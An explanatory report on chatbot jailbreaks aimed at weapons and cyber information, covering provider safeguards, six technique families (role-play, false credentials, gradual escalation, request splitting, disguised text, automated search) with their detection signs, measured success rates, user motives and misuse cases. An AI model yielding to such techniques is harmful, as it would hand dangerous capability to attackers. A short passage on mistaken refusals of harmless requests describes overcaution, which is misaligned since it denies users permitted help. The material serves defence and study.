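# Jailbreaking Chatbots for Dangerous Information, and How Providers Respond

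## What a jailbreak is and how a chatbot is protected

Jailbreaking a chatbot means getting it to give out information its provider has set it up to withhold. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can explain a lot of science and engineering, and a small part of that knowledge would help someone make a biological, chemical or explosive weapon, or break into a computer network. Providers publish rules against such use, train their models to decline, and put further checks around the models. Some users try to get past these protections, often repeatedly. The term comes from owners of iPhones and game consoles, who used it for removing limits the manufacturer had built in.

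### The model and its refusals

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. The text a user types is called a prompt, and prompts and answers together make up a conversation. The model works from the conversation so far each time it writes a reply, so a remark from twenty messages ago can still affect the answer. The conversation usually begins with a system prompt, which the user never sees, where the company running the service sets out what the chatbot is for and how it should behave. A refusal is a reply that declines all or part of a request. For example, a chatbot may explain what a nerve agent does to the body but decline to discuss how anyone makes one.

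A model learns dangerous material before it is trained not to pass it on. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), developers first train a model on text collected in bulk from the internet, which gives it a wide range of abilities, many of them useful and some harmful. They then train it on much smaller sets of model answers and human judgements to shape how it responds to people. Refusals come from this second round, which changes what the model tends to write but leaves much of its knowledge in place. NIST warns that attackers can target this later training to bring harmful abilities back.

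SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, with the company's biology filters switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says the model was highly capable on every biology benchmark SecureBio ran. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the company's next model, also gives SecureBio's results for "helpful-only" versions of both models, which lack the usual biology restrictions.

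### What providers withhold

Developers keep some dangerous material out of the training text, but much dangerous material is also ordinary science. Information with both legitimate and harmful uses is usually called dual-use information. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives two examples in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research isolating the toxic components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash.

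The same difficulty is greater in cybersecurity, because a defender may have to show that an attacker could exploit a flaw to find out whether it is serious. Quarrying and demolition companies routinely use explosives, and textbooks explain the chemistry. A provider that blocked a whole subject would therefore turn away the people who work in it. OpenAI instead blocks some laboratory troubleshooting for the general public and allows organisations it has vetted to get help with a narrowly defined part of it.

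Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would produce many false positives, harmless messages wrongly flagged as violations. In August 2026 it narrowed the block, which cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. Anthropic was cautious because capable attackers also know that dangerous and routine research overlap, and can disguise a dangerous task as routine work.

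The four subjects don't all get the same protection. The special monitoring that OpenAI describes for Astra covers two areas, one biological and chemical, the other cyber. OpenAI doesn't list conventional explosives as a separate area, so anyone judging a service would need to ask separately what covers them.

### What counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that gets a model to provide what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. A series can be a long conversation in which no single message looks alarming. Under this definition, a prompt that fails is only an attempted jailbreak, though the provider still has good reason to take note of it. NIST counts any prompt that a user intends as a way around the restrictions, whether or not it works, and published counts of "jailbreaks" can differ for that reason alone.

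When a model answers a prohibited request made in plain words, a safeguard (any measure a provider uses to prevent, detect or stop misuse of its model) has failed, but this is not a jailbreak because the user did nothing to get around it. The distinction matters when reading test results, because a model can do well on a broad test of dangerous requests and still fail against prepared attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in the summer of 2026, gave safe answers to about 94% of the most severe biology requests in a test that mixed real, synthetic and red-team prompts (red teaming means authorised attempts to defeat a system's safeguards in order to find weaknesses). OpenAI then tested it against attacks that other AI models had written specifically to break OpenAI's earlier models, and on severe biology it resisted in only 10.3% of cases. GPT-6 Astra, after new training against such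 attacks, scored 99.8% and 98.2% on the same two tests. Both tests left out the classifiers that protect the public service, and OpenAI points out that the attack set does not resemble ordinary traffic. Even so, the older model's results show why a chatbot should not be judged by whether it refuses a few blunt requests.

Prompt injection is a different problem, though people often call it jailbreaking too. An attacker hides hostile instructions in material the model will read for a user, such as a web page, an email or a document. This works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, as NIST explains. The user is usually the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and is trying to get around the provider's rules.

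The vocabulary is unsettled. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. He also objected that an earlier edition of NIST's guide, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, wrongly classed jailbreaking as prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts jailbreaks under a wider heading, "direct prompting attacks", and keeps "direct prompt injection" for cases where the user's instructions compete with more trusted ones, such as the system prompt. OpenAI also uses "direct" injection for a user's attempt to override the system's or developer's instructions, and "indirect" for the hidden kind. Readers of safety reports therefore need to check which kind of attack a figure covers. The 99.79% success rate that OpenAI gives for Astra concerns indirect injection and doesn't measure whether a user can talk the model into giving weapons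 advice.

Some developers let anyone download their model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Whoever has the weights can train the refusals away. NIST treats this as a separate class of attack, one that requires control of the model itself and not only the ability to send it messages. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, also lists harmful retraining separately from jailbreaks. The altered model runs on someone's own machine, where the developer cannot screen messages or close accounts. The classifiers, monitoring and bans described below therefore apply only to services that a provider hosts.

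Jailbreaks also vary widely in severity. Some unlock only one mildly objectionable answer. Providers worry most about a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most prohibited requests in a subject, because an attacker can use it at every stage of a long project.

How to grade the cases in between became a public question in June 2026, when the US government issued a directive to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. A jailbreak prompted the directive, and Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic classed it as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic later pointed out that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. Quartz (2026) reported that by the time the government lifted its controls, the company was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scoring scheme. The scheme would rate how much capability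 a jailbreak adds, how broad a range that capability covers, how easily someone could turn the jailbreak into a weapon, and how easy the jailbreak is to discover.

### One message through the layers

A user who asks a hosted chatbot for laboratory help with a dangerous toxin is violating the provider's usage policy, its published rules on what the service may not be used for. Companies handle such requests differently, but OpenAI's account of Astra is detailed enough to follow.

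The trained model is the first barrier. It should recognise the request and refuse, and OpenAI trains it on disguised requests as well as plain ones.

The next protection is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that checks whether a message or answer breaks the rules. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to detect sensitive subjects and a slower one that reasons about the answer to decide whether to block it.

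Cross-conversation monitoring analyzes messages together with earlier ones from other conversations or accounts. Providers use it because a user can split a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that search for unsafe patterns that would not be visible in any single moment.

An account that exceeds a set level of risk may get a deeper automated check and, in some cases, human review.

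Account-level enforcement is action against the user's account, such as a warning, restriction, suspension or ban. OpenAI may also watch the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, or invite the user to apply for vetted access. A law-enforcement referral is a provider's own decision to report a user to the police.

The model and the classifiers can stop an answer before the user has read it. The other protections, which OpenAI calls "offline detection and threat disruption", mostly work afterwards. They can't take back an answer already sent, but they can make further answers harder to get.

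Providers use several layers of protection because they don't expect any one layer to hold. OpenAI calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models" and thinks some universal ones probably exist for any model of the current kind. It says it aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. Adding layers helps only to the extent that they fail on different inputs. If a model gave way to one attack in ten, a classifier missed one in ten, and these failures were independent, one attack in a hundred would get past both. If the same disguises worked against both, the figure would be closer to one in ten. This is why OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

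OpenAI is less concerned about a single biology answer getting past one layer of protection, because it supposes that a person trying to make a weapon would need repeated help with their own specific problems over many steps. Frequent refusals and bans would then make the project hard to sustain. The company presents this as a hypothesis. It seems more persuasive for growing a pathogen than for making a simpler weapon, where one good answer might supply most of what the person lacked.

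### From role-play prompts to layered defences

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and users were soon sharing prompts that asked it to play a character without its rules. The defence at that stage was mostly the model's own training. By 2023 researchers had automated the search for attacks, and NIST records that some of the attacks they found also worked on models other than the one they had used. In 2025 providers began adding many more safeguards around the model. Anthropic introduced classifiers trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. It reported that the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%. This rate is the share of prohibited requests that an attack gets answered within a stated number of tries. The company also offered rewards for reports of universal jailbreaks and hired outside firms to watch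 public forums and black markets for new ones. OpenAI switched on extra biological and chemical safeguards for ChatGPT agent and then for GPT-5's reasoning model. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe harm, and described the step as a precaution. In July 2026 its GPT-5.6 models introduced classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity while it is writing and can pause the answer for a check. With Astra, in September, OpenAI began giving users it has flagged as higher risk a version of the model that refuses a wider range of dual-use requests.

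## Recognising the common techniques

Most published jailbreaks rely on a few methods, even though people have written a huge number of prompts. One competition alone collected 600,000, according to Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), who sorted the methods by how each one acts on the model. Many filters instead use categories of harm, such as weapons or fraud. Those categories help with a blunt request but give little warning during a long conversation in which the user is steering the model and hasn't yet asked for anything prohibited.

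Giarrusso and colleagues divide jailbreak techniques into seven families. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, describes role-play, gradual escalation and automated search. Six groups cover most of the techniques that someone reading transcripts will see.

### Six families and the signs they leave

In role-play, a user asks the model to answer as a character without scruples, or puts the request inside a story or game. The method relies on models complying with requests for fiction, which often needs villains and crimes. One sign is a request for more technical detail than the story needs, because a convincing scene seldom depends on quantities or on a procedure that would work in real life. Another is that the user drops the story as soon as the technical content starts.

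Some users falsely claim a profession or purpose, such as medical research or testing a company's security. The chatbot usually can't check, and many users who say these things are telling the truth. A claim that changes after a refusal, or a request for something anyone in that job would already know, is better evidence of deception than the claim itself. Giarrusso and colleagues put claims of authority over the model, such as being its administrator, in a separate family. These are easier to judge because a real administrator wouldn't normally need to ask in the chat.

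Gradual escalation starts with harmless questions and moves towards prohibited ones in small steps. GAO calls this method "crescendo" and says it exploits a model's tendency to comply. The model's earlier answers also make the next step look like a natural continuation. A reviewer who reads only the flagged message will miss the escalation.

Splitting divides a prohibited request into parts that look harmless, which either the model or the user later combines. It relies on safeguards judging each part separately. A request to combine earlier material may reveal the attempt if all the parts are in one conversation, but if the user spreads them over several, each conversation may look harmless on its own.

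Disguised text keeps the meaning of a request but changes how it looks, for example through misspelling, a cipher, a less common language or an image. A filter may miss a request that the model can still interpret. A person can usually notice encoded text, but programmers send it for ordinary reasons, and someone who writes in a less common language, such as Welsh, probably speaks it. Asking for the answer in cipher too is harder to explain innocently.

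In automated search, software writes a prompt, reads the chatbot's reply and rewrites the prompt until something works. Often one AI model writes the attempts and another scores them. The technique relies on easy retries and on replies that reveal how close each attempt came. It usually shows up in a provider's traffic, which may contain many near-copies of one request, sent faster than anyone could type and sometimes from several accounts.

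Spotting these signs in a real transcript is harder than the descriptions suggest. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 master's students attack Minerva-7B, a small language model trained on Italian and English. The researchers labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations, most with more than one technique. They then gave GPT-5 the user's messages from 91 successful attacks and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of the attacks, or 78.0% when its instructions described the technique families. It missed the same 18 with and without the descriptions. GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques, and found only about a quarter of the broad families the researchers had marked, even with the descriptions and the chatbot's earlier replies to read.

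All 91 conversations were attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The experiment doesn't show how many innocent users GPT-5 would have wrongly flagged, which a provider would need to know before acting on its classifications. For now, the families seem more useful for helping a reviewer decide where to look than for labelling conversations automatically.

### Why the techniques work

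The best-known explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (2023), by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, who studied GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They named two causes.

One reason jailbreaks work is that a model's training objectives can conflict. Developers train a model to continue text in a likely way, to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous requests. These objectives are usually compatible, but a jailbreak can be worded so that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or writing a very unlikely continuation. When Wei and colleagues reworded two such attacks to remove the conflict, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers.

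The other cause, which they called mismatched generalisation, is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than general training. The model may therefore understand a code, format or language that never came up in its safety training, and answer harmful requests written that way instead of refusing.

Role-play mainly exploits the competing objectives, and disguised text exploits the gap in training. Gradual escalation probably draws on both. It makes refusal look inconsistent with the conversation so far, and developers have paid less attention to long conversations. Giarrusso and colleagues complain that existing defences are tested only on single messages. Automated search doesn't depend on either cause in particular, because the software keeps whatever works.

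False claims are harder to handle. A model that balances its objectives well and has seen many similar requests in training could still answer, because answering would be right if the user were telling the truth. More refusal training won't help it tell a toxicologist from someone pretending to be one when both send the same message.

The two causes are still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as a prominent explanation but says researchers don't yet understand well enough why safeguards fail against particular attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on the second cause, suggesting that techniques a model resists individually may succeed together because its safety training didn't cover the combination. Similarly, GAO says developers have blocked "Do Anything Now", a famous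 early version of role-play, but role-play can still succeed, particularly alongside other techniques.

Wei and colleagues did not expect larger models to solve the problem, because a larger model still has competing objectives and may learn to read more kinds of input that the safety training misses. They concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. This is inconvenient for providers, who generally want small, cheap classifiers. If the chatbot can read a cipher and the classifier can't, the classifier will probably let through harmful requests written in it.

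### Why split requests are hard to see

A split request may contain no message that is plainly prohibited by itself. Each question could have come from a student or a laboratory technician, and answering it would usually be right, but the combined answers are harmful. Most of the other techniques involve at least one message or answer that is plainly prohibited once a reviewer has decoded the text or recognised the story as a pretext.

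This also distinguishes splitting from gradual escalation, which can look similar in a transcript. Escalation ends with an answer the model should have refused, but a user who splits a project may never need such an answer.

The model may therefore have made no mistake that its developer could correct through training. Making the model or a classifier stricter about the individual parts would mostly block legitimate questions. Improving the model's ability to detect hidden meaning helps against a cipher, but not much when every message means what it appears to mean.

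How hard it is to detect a harmful request that has been split up depends on where the parts are. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes "reconstruction attacks", which scatter harmful information through a longer input and then have the model reassemble it. Anthropic found its earlier classifiers vulnerable to these attacks, and also to prompts that made the model disguise its answer so that a classifier checking only the answer would miss the harm. In both cases all the evidence is in one exchange, so a classifier that checks the prompt and the answer together has a fair chance of catching the attack.

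A project spread over several conversations contains no such exchange. Cross-conversation monitoring may connect the messages, but it doesn't cover questions the user asked another company's chatbot or researched in a library.

### What has faded and what remains

In 2023, Wei and colleagues' strongest attacks succeeded on more than 96% of their test prompts. The most detailed recent measurement is Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which covers three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, had other AI models attack them using 7,826 harmful requests on subjects ranging from fraud to child safety. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

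| Technique in Franco's tests | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One persuasive rewording, no retries | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewording of one prompt | 7.66% (partial run) | 4.70% (partial run) | not run |
| Branching search over many prompts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The fixed methods include encodings, stock role-play and requests cut up by a set rule. Franco tried each request with six of these methods and counted every try as a separate attempt. The share of requests that succeeded with at least one method could therefore be higher than the rate in the table, though no more than about 1% for Opus 4.8. The ready-made versions of these techniques have nearly stopped working against these models. Franco did not test projects split across conversations, so the result doesn't extend to them.

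Persuasion has remained more effective. It includes appeals to authority, role-play and hypothetical cases, and the attacking model writes new ones for each request. A stock role-play prompt hardly ever works on Opus 4.8, but a story or false purpose fitted to the request sometimes does. Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, did worst. One reworded prompt succeeded against it almost as often as a full search. However, Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, and is confident that it did worse than Fable 5 but not of how much worse.

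Automated search worked to some extent on all three models. Fable 5 looks considerably better than the others in the table, largely because it often gave no answer. Across the two techniques that all three models faced in full, it replied to 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. When the models replied, branching search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5, 10.1% against Opus 4.8 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Counting only replies made little difference to the results for persuasion, which Fable 5 still resisted much better than the others. Someone comparing two chatbots should ask for both the reply rate and the success rate among replies, since a model can score well by declining often.

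Franco found that most successful searches took only one or two rounds of rewriting, so a provider that watched only for floods of near-identical prompts would miss many of them. Franco also read a sample of the harmful answers that Fable 5.1 gave in response to persuasion. About a fifth began like a refusal or a safety lesson and then supplied what the user wanted. A reviewer who read only the opening lines would mark these as safe.

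The figures are better evidence of which techniques still work than of how easily someone could get help with a weapon. Franco tested the models through an API and did not simulate the filters and monitoring of a public service. None of the 55 subcategories of request deals specifically with biological, chemical or explosive weapons, and results varied widely by subject. On cybersecurity requests, branching search succeeded 11.4% of the time against Opus 4.8 but about 1% or less against the two Fable models.

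Brinsa's *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026) reports that in the covert tests from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prewritten prompts from public sources failed on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The testers then got past the safeguards by improvising new prompts based on each chatbot's answers.

The evidence on gradual escalation is sparser and more mixed. In Giarrusso and colleagues' contest, the family of techniques that includes it had the highest success rate of the seven, at 17.2%. Disguised text had the lowest, at 9.4%, while plain requests succeeded 6.4% of the time. The contest used Minerva-7B, which is far weaker than a current commercial model, so the ranking is more informative than the rates. *Automating Deception* (2025) found that earlier conversation made GPT-4o mini much more likely to comply, while Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted almost every time.

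*ADVERSA* (2026) tested three newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, in five conversations each. Four of the fifteen conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them at the first message. Claiming an academic purpose was enough to jailbreak both Claude and Gemini. The attacker adapted after a refusal only in the GPT-5.2 case. Fifteen conversations are far too few to rank the models, but they show that a jailbreak doesn't always require a long conversation.

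Disguise also remains useful to experts, though the stock versions have faded. Of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), most of them from experienced red-teamers, 19 used ciphers. Poetry can also serve as a disguise, and The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) lists it among the many methods that have got past Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

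Results for one company's flagship models don't apply to every model a business might deploy. In an NBC News test republished in the AI Incident Database, oss20b and oss120b, two models that OpenAI lets anyone download, gave clear instructions for harmful requests in 243 of 250 tries using a single jailbreak prompt. An organisation that builds its chatbot on such a model can't assume that the old copied prompts are harmless.

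## Why users keep trying

Most attempts to jailbreak a leading commercial chatbot now fail, yet people keep trying. Some want the prohibited information. Many others are playing, or are annoyed that the chatbot has refused something harmless. Motive matters to providers because it affects what will make someone stop. A person who is playing may give up once it gets tedious, but an engineer who needs working missile software probably won't.

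### The motives

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on ordinary users. It surveyed 906 UK adults who used a chatbot at least once a week in the summer of 2024. About a quarter, 231 people, had deliberately tried to get something the chatbot had refused, and 117 of them had done so several times. Respondents could give more than one reason; 129 were exploring what the chatbot could do, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted specific information.

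The survey counted any attempt to get past a refusal, however innocent. One respondent wanted help with a gory scene for a book they were writing. Respondents did not have to say what information they wanted. The list of reasons did not include wanting to hurt someone, though few people would have admitted to that.

Curiosity and sport were also the main motives in the best-known interview study, *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023). The researchers interviewed 28 people who were openly sharing ways to make language models misbehave in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. Most did it for fun. Some made a game of getting the model to supply a drug recipe or ideas for crimes, so a dangerous request doesn't prove that the person wants to use the answer. All of them said they meant no harm, but the researchers had recruited people who posted in public, and they acknowledged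 that participants were unlikely to confess a crime to them.

Several of the 28 also enjoyed the attention. About 100,000 people saw one of their posts, in which ChatGPT rewrote a rap song in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*. They borrowed each other's prompts and were careful to give credit. *Blind Compliance* (2026) describes hobbyists as among the main producers and distributors of jailbreaks, with values similar to those of older hacker communities.

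Few people who publish jailbreak prompts keep doing so for long. The 2023 study *Do Anything Now* collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online over a year. Of the 803 accounts that posted them, 632 shared only one prompt, and just 28 kept posting for more than 100 days. The most prolific account posted 36 prompts over about eight months. These figures don't include people who only copy jailbreaks.

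Mistaken refusals give people with no interest in jailbreaking a reason to start. According to research summarised in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), users find a short, unexplained refusal more frustrating than one that explains itself or offers safe general information. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16, including both users and mental-health professionals, about refusals in mental-health conversations. When one user remarked that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. Another gave up on ChatGPT after several refusals and went to Gemini. The study drew its examples mainly from complaints posted online, so it can't show how common this is. One person in the UK survey kept trying because they were certain that the chatbot had misread a harmless request.

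Researchers keep trying because finding failures is their work. The people interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) took it up to fill technical gaps, to make models safer, to meet their organisation's priorities, or because they had noticed ordinary users doing it. An unauthorised researcher may look just like an attacker in a provider's logs.

Criminals want help with fraud, phishing and malicious software. Their forums, discussed below, offer some evidence of how they go about it. There is less systematic evidence for intent to hurt people than for any other motive. The public record is mostly individual cases, such as the poison and bioweapon queries to ChatGPT discussed later in connection with the police.

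### Why the proportions are unknown

Chat logs have not settled why users keep trying, though they might seem a better guide than what people say about themselves. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025), the largest analysis, classed about 110,000 of 2.2 million conversations, or 5%, as jailbreak attempts. It used toxic language to identify them because intent is hard to measure reliably. This method could count a user who swore at the chatbot as an attacker and miss someone who asked politely for help with a weapon.

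*WildChat* (2024) is a collection of a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT's models in return for sharing their data. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6% of user messages, and 88.5% of the flagged ones were sexual. This suggests that much of the pressure on safeguards at the time was unrelated to weapons. But the service required no account, and people had shared links to it on Reddit, so it may have attracted more of these messages than an ordinary chatbot.

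Public logs also make it hard to tell who came back. WildChat identifies a user only by a scrambled internet address, which *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) treats as far less reliable than the logins and cookies available to a provider. Someone who uses two networks can be counted as two people, and several people who share an office network can be counted as one. Providers could study persistence much better with their own records. No published figure shows what share of persistent users are hobbyists, frustrated customers, criminals or would-be killers.

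### Why one refusal seldom settles it

A refusal usually affects only the conversation in which it occurs, unless the service carries memories over to the next one. The provider may still have a record of the first attempt, but the model normally doesn't have access to it in a new conversation.

A chatbot can also refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. The language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the service usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. An expert testing *JailbreakHunter* (2024), a tool for searching chat logs, found 503 WildChat conversations in which the model first refused and later produced harmful content. In one of them, the user got past the refusal by sending the same query again.

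Trying a jailbreak takes little effort. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. Creo and colleagues found that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than normal chat by measures such as vocabulary and readability, even on platforms popular with people who test chatbots' limits. Users' messages also did not become more complex over time. They took this as evidence against an endless arms race with everyday users. Their conclusion is weakened by crude labels and by logs that come largely from a period when simple methods worked better than they do now.

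Users don't have to write their own jailbreaks. Many of the jailbreak prompts in *WildChat* were exact copies of ones circulating online. "Do Anything Now" appeared 2,337 times from 531 users, about four times each, and got a flagged answer 16% of the time. The most popular prompt appeared 3,903 times from only 211 users, about 18 times each, and got a flagged answer 62% of the time. Some of the repeated attempts in a provider's logs may therefore come from people reusing a prompt that works, rather than from people who keep failing.

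New models give people a reason to try old methods again, because a newer model can be easier to jailbreak, as Fable 5.1 was in Franco's persuasion tests. The most prolific account in *Do Anything Now* quickly carried its prompts over from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Updates also break existing methods, so users who want the same results have to look for new methods.

A user blocked by one provider can open another account or go to a competitor, as the disappointed ChatGPT user did. The competitor normally doesn't know about the earlier refusals.

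### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose each try succeeds with the same chance *p*, and no try affects any other. One try fails with chance 1 − *p*, and *n* tries all fail with chance (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each try independently has a probability *p* = 1% of working, a user who tries 100 times has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is about 50% after 69 tries and 95% after 299.

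| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If each try is ten times less likely to succeed, the user needs about ten times as many tries for the same overall chance of success. That is a serious obstacle for someone typing by hand, but much less of one for software. An attack success rate therefore means little without the number of tries.

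A provider has to consider all its users' attempts together. If they make a million attempts, each with a 0.01% chance of success, the provider should expect about 100 successes, even though a person who tries ten times has only about a one in a thousand chance of succeeding.

Real tries are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates the chance of success when *p* is an average over requests that differ in difficulty. If one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%, but someone who repeats a randomly chosen request 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success, not the 63% the formula gives. Franco's 3% success rate for a single persuasive rewording against Opus 4.8 is an average over thousands of requests, so it doesn't follow that trying 100 rewordings of any one request would give a 95% chance that at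 least one works.

The formula gives too low a figure when users learn from their failures, as GAO's testers did. Sharing has a similar effect, since one user's success can quickly raise other users' chances.

Tries within one conversation affect each other too. Earlier replies stay in the text the model works from, so a refusal may make another refusal more likely, and a concession may make one less likely. The provider can also react, lowering *p* by correcting the model or watching the account more closely, or limiting *n* by banning the user.

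A user may need more than one success. If a project needs ten separate answers and each try has a 1% chance of succeeding, getting all ten takes about 1,000 tries on average. A universal jailbreak removes most of that work.

### Where people share and sell jailbreaks

The best-known public forum was Reddit's r/ChatGPTJailbreak. It had about 13,000 members in 2023 and more than 229,000 when Reddit closed it in December 2025, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb. Reddit said in its notice only that the forum had broken Rule 8, which usually concerns interference with the normal use of the site. Members said they had received no warning. At about the same time, the social network X added a ban on jailbreaking to its terms of service, effective January 2026.

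Many displaced users went to Discord, a chat service where groups are often invitation-only. Sharing had moved between platforms before. Most prompts collected for *Do Anything Now* came from Reddit and Discord until August 2023, but websites that collect prompts supplied more than three-quarters from September. Closing a large forum makes jailbreaks harder for casual users to find. It may also make new ones harder for providers to spot, since anyone could read the Reddit forum.

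On cybercrime forums, demand for jailbreaks seems to exceed the supply of working ones. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts and messages from the cybercrime underground. They found much interest in AI but growing frustration since late 2024. Jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted only days or a week. Most people who adopted AI used ordinary commercial products, and beginners got more out of ready-made hacking scripts than out of AI. The researchers also think jailbroken chatbots matter less as hacking tutors than people claim, because newcomers value the company and identity they find on a forum as much as the knowledge.

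Hughes and colleagues review two earlier studies that are consistent with this. One analyzed 160 forum threads and found that users mostly discussed jailbreaking or adopting mainstream tools and had little success with AI products made for crime. The other examined 212 services selling jailbroken access and found that they relied on eight underlying services. The number of advertisements is therefore a poor measure of how many working methods exist.

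AI is also a minor topic on at least one large criminal forum. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) searched fraud-related discussions on Dread, a dark web forum, for 32 AI-related terms. Only 0.40% of posts and 0.27% of comments contained any of them, and many of those were unrelated to jailbreaks.

Reports from security companies are more alarming. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* (2026) describes a seller on Telegram who claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, and a forum user who claimed to have got past Fable 5's restrictions within a day of its release. ZeroFox, which sells threat monitoring, reports no test of either claim. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, and cheated buyers can hardly complain to the authorities.

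Forum posts could still miss capable groups that have no reason to advertise. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers abuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes suspected members of the ShinyHunters extortion group using Claude throughout large data thefts. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical. Both accounts may be right, since AI could help a few skilled groups a great deal and most forum users only a little.

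### The weapons cases at Anthropic

The same report contains eleven cases related to weapons, six conventional and five biological. Many of the people involved seem to have been engineers, scientists or officials doing their jobs. All eleven cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more powerful Fable or Mythos models.

Three of the conventional cases were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group was developing guided rockets and missiles and used Claude in place of human programmers. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests, partly because the group hid its purpose and split the work among many sessions. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong.

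One of the Russian cases involved a drone swarm project, which Anthropic attributes to a small team of freelancers. The company linked nine accounts to the team, eight of which had done only ordinary freelance work. The other Russian case involved a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who was buying goods with both civilian and military uses. In China, one user posed as an American defence manufacturer while working on an anti-torpedo system. Another, apparently a military researcher, was building software for electronic warfare and attacks on air defences. A third wrote intelligence briefings on microwave weapons.

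Anthropic found most of these users through its own investigations into suspected weapons development. In the electronic-warfare case, account data and material flagged by its safeguards pointed to Chinese military research institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to each operation and in some cases passed information to governments and other companies. It has also introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. The bans couldn't take away what the users had already built. The Yemeni group, for example, had simulation tools that worked without Claude.

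The biological cases involved working scientists, some of whom reached Claude through resellers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Anthropic withheld their names and countries and does not claim they intended harm. The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on the chikungunya virus. The research was to take place at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models.

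Anthropic banned the associated accounts, helped take down the networks that disguised the users' location, and told governments and the other AI companies affected. The platform's operator was back within days, and then changed the platform so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models.

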